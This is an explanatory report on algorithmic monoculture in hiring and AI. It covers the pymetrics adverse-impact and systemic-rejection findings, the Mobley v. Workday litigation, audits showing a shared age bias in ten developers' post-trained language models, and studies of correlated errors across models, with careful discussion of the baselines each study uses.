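The games did not ask for a name, race or age, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview by Smith (2026), Bana guesses that behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. One game measured appetite for risk by having players pop balloons, and people who have been poor may approach risk differently. Bana says another possible cause is that the models learned from each firm's current staff, who were probably not very diverse. Bana notes that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

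The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says the tools increase racial bias, but the data can't establish that without showing how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without the tools. The nearest comparison the researchers offer is an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent fictitious résumés to large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. That figure and the percentage for the algorithms come from different tests on different jobs, so they can't show whether the algorithms were better or worse than ordinary recruitment.

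About 60 per cent of the records don't include the applicant's race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known, so they expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. Their expectation holds for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that collect data on race may differ from those that don't.

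These results show that one vendor's method produced large racial gaps at many positions, and that 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of those positions. They are weaker evidence that the gaps affected the same people repeatedly. The 36,921 Black applicants to the flagged positions submitted 39,986 applications for them, an average of 1.08 each, so most encountered such a gap only once in the data. They may have encountered others through vendors whose records no outsider has seen.

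### Rejection everywhere

Systemic rejection, a separate measure that ignores race, is the share of applicants whom the algorithms recommended for none of the positions they applied for. Some applicants would get no recommendations by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues compare the observed share with the share expected if the decisions were independent.

If an applicant tries for k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance of no recommendation under independence is

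(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

For three positions with rejection rates of 30, 40 and 50 per cent, an applicant's chance of being rejected from all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 per cent if the decisions are independent. The baseline is the average of this chance over everyone who applied for k positions. If the baseline were 6 per cent and 15 per cent of these applicants got no recommendation, the excess of 9 percentage points would measure outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get the same result from different decision-makers.

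Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. The researchers plot their baseline on a chart without printing its values, but it can be roughly estimated. If every position rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average in the data, and the decisions were independent, 3.1 per cent of people would get no recommendation from four applications and 0.02 per cent would get none from ten. If every position rejected half, the figures would be 6.3 and 0.1 per cent.

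The large gap at ten applications is based on only 522 people, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. More than 84 per cent of applicants applied for just one position. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual selection rate, so it accounts for the possibility that frequent applicants chose selective positions. The observed rate was above this baseline at every number of applications.

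Applying to a second employer also gave applicants less of a second chance than they might have expected. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 models were used by more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Anyone who applied to both employers in such a pair within 330 days got the same score at each. Few people did, so these shared models explain little of the excess. More of it probably comes from different models that gave similar weight to the same stored game results. The measure also counts positions rather than employers, so one model may have scored some people several times when they applied for similar jobs at a single firm.

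Another possible distortion is that people who find work stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may include unusually many who kept failing. To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every model assessed every person, so nobody could drop out of the simulation after a success.

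Everyone got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models, about one in ten. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had at least one applicant in common with the models that had assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 they had actually faced. When the researchers drew models at random from this smaller range, the share of people with no recommendation first fell below 0.1 per cent at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

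The lowest-scoring applicant shows how the excess arises. About one model in ten recommends this person, who has roughly a one in three chance of being rejected by all of 10 models drawn at random from the 495, and about a 6 per cent chance with 25 models. Someone whom half the models recommend has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being rejected by all 10. Since 0.1 per cent of 939 people is about one person, the figure of 25 depends heavily on a few people with very low scores and is approximate.

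### Could real differences between applicants explain it?

An excess over the independence baseline shows that outcomes for the same person are related, but not that a shared algorithm is the cause. The excess can also arise among employers that have nothing in common and assess applicants separately, if some applicants are less qualified than others. For example, one applicant in five might be poorly qualified and have a 15 per cent chance of passing at any employer, while the rest have a 65 per cent chance, giving an average pass rate of 55 per cent.

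Under the independence baseline, 4.1 per cent of people who make four applications, and 0.03 per cent of people who make ten, would fail everywhere. The actual figures in this example are 11.6 and 3.9 per cent, because almost all of the people who fail everywhere are in the poorly qualified fifth. These are close to the 10 and 4 per cent in the pymetrics data, even though the employers in the example share nothing with one another.

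Bommasani and colleagues try to rule out the possibility that systemic rejection is a general feature of hiring. They use data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who submitted about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. The companies used a mixture of human and automated screening, probably from several vendors. If systemic rejection were a general feature, it should exceed the baseline at these companies too. The observed rates did not exceed the baseline, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the two.

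| Data | Applications | Applicants | Rejected everywhere | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | 4 | 35,712 | 10% | About 3–6% (rough estimate) |
| pymetrics | 10 | 522 | 4% | About 0.02–0.1% (rough estimate) |
| Fictitious résumés | 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Fictitious résumés | 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

To isolate discrimination, Kline, Rose and Walters designed their résumés to be equally appealing apart from features such as the applicant's name and age. This removed the differences in skill and experience that would lead unrelated employers to agree about real applicants. The experiment had no equivalent of the poorly qualified fifth, so its rejections would look nearly independent even if employers' judgements of real applicants were strongly correlated.

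Kline, Rose and Walters did not generally send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues also had to reconstruct the experiment's "applicants". They counted résumés as the same person when they matched on features including name, race, gender and club memberships. The jobs were all entry-level, and the outcome was a callback, which about a quarter of applications received.

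The comparison shows that the baseline gives sensible results when applicants are interchangeable, but it can't establish that the excess in the pymetrics data is specific to algorithms from one vendor. The researchers suggest only that it may be. They acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted success at work. A better comparison would follow the same real people through several unrelated vendors' algorithms.

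What employers should do depends on how much of the excess comes from each source. If the people pymetrics rejected everywhere were really unsuited to the jobs, a second vendor would tend to reject them too, and using different vendors would help little. If they had a poor session with the games, or if the method misjudged people like them, another vendor would give them a fresh chance. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they do. This would give employers some of the missing evidence, and it would require only a few extra interviews if the sample were small.

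The adverse-impact results do not depend on the comparison with fictitious résumés. They do not show whether the gaps were justified, for example by a link between the games and job performance, or whether another method would have worked as well for the employers with smaller gaps.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Each of the 555 classifiers served a particular kind of role, and none was a general-purpose model. They shared the games, the stored results and the method of training. Employers that screen CVs with one language model would share the model itself, which could make their decisions agree more closely, but they would also give it different instructions and job descriptions, which could have the opposite effect. The rates of 10 and 4 per cent are therefore no guide to the rates a language model would produce.

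The difficulty of removing bias by hiding names is more likely to carry over to language models. The pymetrics models used only game results and still produced racial gaps, whereas a CV contains schools, clubs and addresses that may indicate someone's race or age. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether language models are biased when they assess people.

The problem with pooled audits applies to any supplier with many customers. A developer could test a model on a large mixture of jobs, find an overall ratio of 0.90 and miss severe gaps in some jobs. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools appear to allow pooling, since official guidance describes a vendor combining data from several employers for a single bias audit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately. This would be harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know which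 customers use it for hiring or whom they reject.

The scale could also be much larger. The pymetrics data include 156 employers. HireVue, another screening company, had more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 as customers in May 2023. But market share alone doesn't show how often a vendor's customers reject the same people.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may decide whether applicants can hold one vendor responsible for screening at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that Mobley alleges companies using Workday's AI tools rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours of his applying. The suit alleges discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies.

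A hundred rejections are weak evidence on their own. According to the plaintiffs, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would receive no offers. But if only 2 per cent of applications for the jobs someone wants succeed, the chance of 100 rejections is 13 per cent.

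The employers made the final decisions, so Mobley first had to show that a vendor could be liable. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects.

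In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action against Workday for age discrimination. Workday objected that the effect of its tools could differ between employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court rejected this argument, reasoning that the applicants shared one injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that courts examine such approvals more closely once the parties have gathered evidence.

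Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin kept claims under California law and under the federal ban on disability discrimination, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The same month, Law360 reported that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. The plaintiffs therefore can't use those tests to check for the kind of gap that appeared at pymetrics.

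On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's case, largely that there was no common cause. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chose whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence the features scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

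These are one party's arguments, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminated. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

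## An age bias shared by ten developers' language models

Employers can give a language model a job advert and some CVs and ask it whom to interview. Employers that use different developers' models may still reject the same people if the models have similar biases. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested how far ten developers' models agree about candidates, and whether they agree because of the candidates' qualifications or because of their race, gender and age.

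The researchers tested two versions of each model. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. A bias that appears only in the assistant probably comes from post-training.

### Eight versions of each candidate

Bone and colleagues generated candidates for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, using statistics on real job adverts and online career profiles. In each prompt, they described a vacancy and two candidates and asked which candidate the employer should interview. Each candidate had a name, a job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and a few skills.

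The researchers made ten such prompts for each occupation and then eight versions of each prompt, changing only one of the two candidates. This candidate's name signalled whether they were Black or white and male or female, and their graduation year implied an age below 35 or above 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the altered candidate listed first in half of the trials. Across the 76 occupations, each model made 121,600 choices.

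The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which a model picks the altered candidate. Two models can have similar callback rates because they share a bias or because they agree about who suits the job. An invented example shows how the study separates these two causes.

| Altered candidate | Model A's callback rate | Model B's callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering job, young white man | 80% | 70% |
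| Engineering job, older white man | 60% | 55% |
| Teaching job, young white man | 35% | 40% |
| Teaching job, older white man | 15% | 25% |

The researchers measure bias by subtracting the young white man's rate from the rate for each other version of the same candidate. Model A's rate falls by 20 points with age and model B's by 15, so the models share a bias. The researchers measure agreement other than shared bias by averaging the rates across all versions. Model A averages 70 per cent for the engineer and 25 per cent for the teacher, and model B averages 62.5 and 32.5 per cent. Both models therefore rate the engineer more highly against the competition than they rate the teacher, whatever the engineer's age.

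Bone and colleagues calculate the correlation between each pair of models on both measures. They call the second "residual correlation" because it covers agreement about anything except the altered candidate's race, gender and age. Qualifications are the most likely source of this agreement, but it could also include a shared preference for certain schools or a shared reaction to the rival's age, which stays the same in all eight versions. The residual measure therefore probably includes some age bias, though not much, because age explains little of the variation in callback rates.

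### Ten models, one direction

After post-training, all ten models picked older candidates less often than younger ones with the same profile, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates. The table gives the differences in callback rate, rounded to whole points.

| Model (developer) | Older, before post-training | Older, after | Black, after | Female, after |
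|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −6 | −13 | +3 | 0 |
| Granite 4 (IBM) | 0 | −10 | +1 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 (Allen AI) | −5 | −9 | 0 | +2 |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | −2 | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Moonlight (Moonshot AI) | 0 | −5 | +5 | +1 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 0 | −5 | 0 | +10 |
| Ernie 4.5 (Baidu) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 (TII) | −4 | −2 | 0 | +5 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | −1 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
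| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Race and gender mattered less in most models, and where they had a clear effect, it favoured Black and female candidates. Post-training raised the callback rate of Black candidates by 1.5 points on average, but the shift was close to zero without Gemma and Granite, whose base versions had disfavoured Black candidates by about 7 points. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, or 0.5 without Nemotron.

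The models may have reacted to how quickly applicants seemed to have advanced, rather than to age itself. The profiles give a current job title but no career history, so a senior engineer who graduated in 1991 may seem to have advanced more slowly than one who graduated in 2016. Older applicants lose out in either case, but an employer that supplied full CVs could correct that impression and might see a smaller gap.

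### Rejection by nine models out of ten

Bone and colleagues count a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models pick them in fewer than half of the trials, a measure adapted from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The base models systemically rejected 5.6 per cent of candidates, and the post-trained models 17.3 per cent. If each model favoured one candidate in each pair independently and at random, the figure would be about 1.1 per cent. If the models always agreed, it would be about 50 per cent, because they would all reject the same candidate in each pair.

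The 17.3 per cent figure does not predict how many people would fail to get an interview anywhere, because it includes people who lose narrowly. Suppose nine models each pick someone in 45 per cent of trials and the tenth in 55 per cent. This person counts as systemically rejected, but if ten employers each asked a different model once, the chance of at least one callback would be 99.8 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10 for one candidate at a time, the rate was below 1 per cent for every group with the base models and between 47 and 55 per cent with the post-trained ones. Both formats show a large rise after post-training.

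Most of that rise comes from agreement about who is better qualified. The average correlation between two models increased by 0.377 on the residual measure and by 0.092 on the bias measure. How closely a candidate's title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in callback rates before post-training and 16.5 per cent after. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5 per cent both times.

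Systemic rejection was higher for all eight demographic groups with the post-trained models than with the base models. It ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent across groups with the base models and from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent with the post-trained models. A shared bias against older people can't explain an increase for every group, because it would have helped the young.

Age explains most of the difference between groups. After post-training, the average rate was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. If older candidates had faced the same rate as younger ones, the overall rate would have been 14.5 per cent instead of 17.3 per cent, and the increase would have been about a quarter smaller.

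Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made systemic rejection more unequal. The gap between the most and least rejected groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The gap seems the better measure here because it reflects how many more people per hundred are rejected in one group than in the other.

### Is agreement about merit a harm?

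If ten models agree because they can all recognise a suitable candidate, they are doing what employers want. Employers could reduce systemic rejection to the level expected from coin tosses by choosing at random, but few people would call that an improvement, and with a fixed number of jobs, no more people would have work. Hedden and Raghavan add that passing a first screen does little for someone who doesn't then get the job, although they accept that an interview can give practice and encouragement.

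Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, takes the opposite view. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap and practical alternative would leave fewer people in that position. She would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening. The argument is most persuasive for people who narrowly miss out, because an employer loses little by choosing at random between two candidates whom a model rates almost equally. Randomness would help someone plainly unsuited to the work less, since they would get more interviews but probably no job.

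Employers can also suffer when they agree on whom to hire. Hedden and Raghavan note that if employers all pursue the same few people, some may fail to fill their jobs. Bone and colleagues point to labour economics, in which the workers everyone wants gain bargaining power, pay and job stability while other workers lose them.

Both sides should care whether the models judge merit accurately. Bone and colleagues measure qualifications by how closely a profile's text matches the vacancy's, and they have no data on how well anyone would do the job. If all ten models overvalue a close match, a good engineer with an unusual career will lose to weaker candidates at every employer that uses one of them. That would harm the engineer and the employers even if the number of jobs is fixed. The models' shared judgement of merit is a benefit to the extent that it is accurate, which the study can't establish.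 The age penalty is easier to assess because it appears between profiles with the same title, degree and skills.

### How post-training could produce a shared bias

Bone and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a developer trains a model on example requests paired with good answers, contributes to the bias. Developers can draw these examples from the same public collections, so a slant in the examples could reach many models. The evidence comes from Olmo, a model that Allen AI has released in versions from successive training stages. The penalty for older candidates rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 9.3 points over two further stages, in which the model learned from comparisons between answers and from tasks whose answers a program can check.

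Olmo's ability to match candidates to jobs also improved most at this stage, so a developer can't simply skip it. The researchers suggest that firms write their own fine-tuning examples instead of using common public ones, and that regulators measure how strongly different firms' biases correlate. But Olmo is only one model, and the study does not compare the ten developers' training data.

Post-training may instead have amplified a bias that was already there. Across the ten models, the average effect of well-matched skills on the callback rate grew 2.3-fold, and the average age penalty grew 2.7-fold, from 2.1 to 5.7 points. Models that choose less randomly respond more strongly to everything in a profile, including the graduation year. The base versions of Granite, Moonlight and Nemotron barely responded to skills, so the lack of an age gap in their choices is weak evidence that they had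 no bias to amplify. If this explanation is right, changing the fine-tuning examples might not be enough to remove the bias, because it would come from the text the base models learn from. Bone and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which this earlier training had the most influence on a model's biases.

A larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage of disabled candidates two and a half times as large. It also increased the weight on qualifications three- to fivefold. In the safety portion of Olmo's fine-tuning data, Wang and colleagues found less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities, which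 could be why disabled candidates did not benefit in the same way.

### Newer and larger models

The ten models in the age study have between 14 and 35 billion parameters because Bone and colleagues needed each to fit on a single graphics processor. The models had to answer with only a name, so they could not reason in writing before choosing. Employers can use larger models, let them reason and give them full CVs.

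Wang and colleagues used full CVs that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. They tested 29 models with up to 235 billion parameters, as well as commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 of them favoured Black candidates, while the models differed on disability. On average, a woman would win about 53 of 100 contests against an equally qualified man. If the contests were independent, a man's chance of losing ten in a row would be 0.17 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent at even odds.

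The models favoured Black applicants over white applicants, whereas researchers have found that human employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. Wang and colleagues add that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so an applicant can find work elsewhere, while models from different developers share the same preferences. A small bias at every employer could therefore be harder for applicants to avoid than a large bias at a few.

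An audit that assessed candidates one at a time found much smaller effects. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked for a yes or no on each profile separately. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.1 percentage points higher for white-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear racial gap and nine had higher yes rates for Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

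The format may account for some of the difference. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an earlier study in which models favoured female names when choosing between two candidates, but rated male and female names almost equally when they saw each CV alone. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a win for one side. But a sparse prompt may also hide a bias that would appear in real use. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the firm, job title, location and date of each vacancy. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. The models then showed gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

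Models forced to choose between candidates also share a bias unrelated to demographics. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, choose between equally qualified candidates. All six favoured whoever came first on the page, and in hiring this effect was larger than the effect of demographics. If many employers listed applicants alphabetically, people with names late in the alphabet could be rejected repeatedly. The age study controls for this by presenting each pair in both orders, and an employer could do the same.

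None of these audits of larger models isolates the effect of age on hiring. Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did not vary age, and Bhargava and colleagues changed it together with other characteristics. The National's *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (2026) reports that when Alysia Blackham, a law professor in Melbourne, asked ChatGPT to recommend people with enthusiasm and new ideas for the technology industry, it suggested groups aged 21 to 45. The wording of her request may have influenced the answer. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT gave older men higher ratings than women from the same initial information. In the ten-model study, by contrast, the age penalty was about the same for men and women.

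A model's stated opinions can also show the opposite bias from its choices. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models to respond to statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. A developer that tested for age bias only with questions like these could miss a bias against older workers that appears when the model has to pick someone.

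## Whether models from different companies make the same mistakes

A bank worried about faults in one company's model can add a second model from another company, but this protects its customers only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong. The ten models in the age study shared a bias, but the study couldn't count their mistakes because hiring decisions have no set of correct answers to check against. On tasks with known answers, researchers have found that models from different companies often fail on the same cases. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to similarities between the models and how much is due to cases that are difficult for any model.

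### Shared training data and shared foundation models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced outcome homogenization and tested whether one cause is that decision-makers build their models from the same components. They divided the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed independently, so a ratio above 1 means more joint failures than expected.

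One set of experiments used German credit records and a US census survey. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether someone was a good credit risk or whether their loan was above a certain size. The experiments compared models trained on the same sample of records with models each trained on a separate sample from the same population. Sharing a sample usually raised the ratio, though not always. Error rates were almost the same either way, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

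Sharing a foundation model had less predictable results. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and text, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the adapted models to fail the same people more often than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch had the higher ratio, possibly because they had seen only the celebrity photographs and had all picked up the same quirks. In experiments with text, outcomes were more alike when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged shared model than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

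These models were far smaller than today's and did simple classification, so the results provide little evidence about how alike current chatbots are, but they do show that listing shared components is a poor substitute for counting shared failures.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial AI systems fail on the same inputs. It compared three companies' systems on each of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising emotions in faces, and recognising spoken commands. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table includes three of the datasets, with the independence baseline calculated by multiplying the systems' error rates.

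| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Takeaway reviews (Waimai) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to one system did little to reduce the number of cases that all three got wrong. Amazon's system made 303 fewer errors on the Waimai reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It now judged correctly 78 reviews that all three systems had misjudged, but it began to misjudge 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong, so the number of joint failures didn't fall. Across all the improvements in the data, cases that the other two systems got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a system could have fixed, but only about 10 per cent of its gains.

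People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin growths, each malignant or benign. Both pairs made joint errors more often than chance would produce, and the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. But only the models' joint errors showed a racial pattern. Their rate of joint errors was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. A patient with dark skin would therefore have gained less from a second model's opinion than a patient with light skin.

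### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The paper compares 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options and random agreement would have been 13 per cent. Pairs of the 349 models there agreed 42 per cent of the time.

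More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about 2 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

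Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and 70 per cent of those who get it wrong choose Sydney while 15 per cent choose each of the other two wrong cities. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will agree about 54 per cent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to a given question match. This removes the effect of tempting options, but it would also remove the effect of any misconception that every model shares.

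Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes account of how confident models are. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the results. If one model gives four options 60, 30, 10 and 0 per cent, and the other gives them 50, 40, 10 and 0 per cent, the agreement is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43. The overall observed agreement is the average over all questions.

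The expected agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest evenly among the wrong options. If two models give the correct option an average probability of 70 per cent on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

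Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Correlation also rises with capability among simulated traders. The rise in CAPA was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the finding that post-training made the hiring choices of ten developers' models more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers argue that difficulty does not explain the rise. But difficulty could still explain part of the similarity at every level of accuracy.

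### Errors in forecasts and estimates

Exam questions differ greatly from most uses of AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and scientific advances. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82.

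Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, since the events dated from 2019 to 2025. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95 per cent confident. Removing them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter can't catch answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

A more serious problem is that both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome, so the errors are highly correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose two people write down random probabilities that average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. Both forecasts are almost always too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The figures of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore don't show that the three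 models share blind spots. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is informative only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, although any forecaster who stays close to 50 per cent will also overestimate "yes" if most of the events don't happen.

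Spiro also looked for signs that the models' bias had passed to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast before November with its forecast in February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the truth, as people do when they learn more. After allowing for this, a gap of 10 points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points towards the models, not distinguishable from zero.

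This is weak evidence that bias doesn't spread. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, with more accurate forecasts than any of the three models. ChatGPT had also been available to the forecasters for only about two months, and the models in the study did not yet exist. In a separate comparison across five topics, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT already resembled the models' biases. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to be sure.

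Numerical estimates show more directly how much a second supplier helps. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models, so switching models helped only a little. At a correlation of 0.59, the average of 30 models' answers is about as reliable as the average of 1.65 independent answers, or 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59). Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than unrelated models. The researchers list similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of the correlation. They removed the answers in the key that they suspected were wrong, and the results changed little.

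### Are the models alike, or are some questions hard?

Every figure for excess agreement depends on a null model, a description of how the answers would look if the AI models had nothing in common beyond the similarities it allows for. The independence baseline in the pymetrics study is an example. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of null model can determine the result.

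Unrelated models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, just as unrelated employers can reject the same applicants because those applicants are weak. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two models each fail 10 per cent of the easy questions and 70 per cent of the hard ones, and their results on any given question are independent.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
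|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both wrong, predicted from that error rate | 1% | 49% | 16% |
| Both actually wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |

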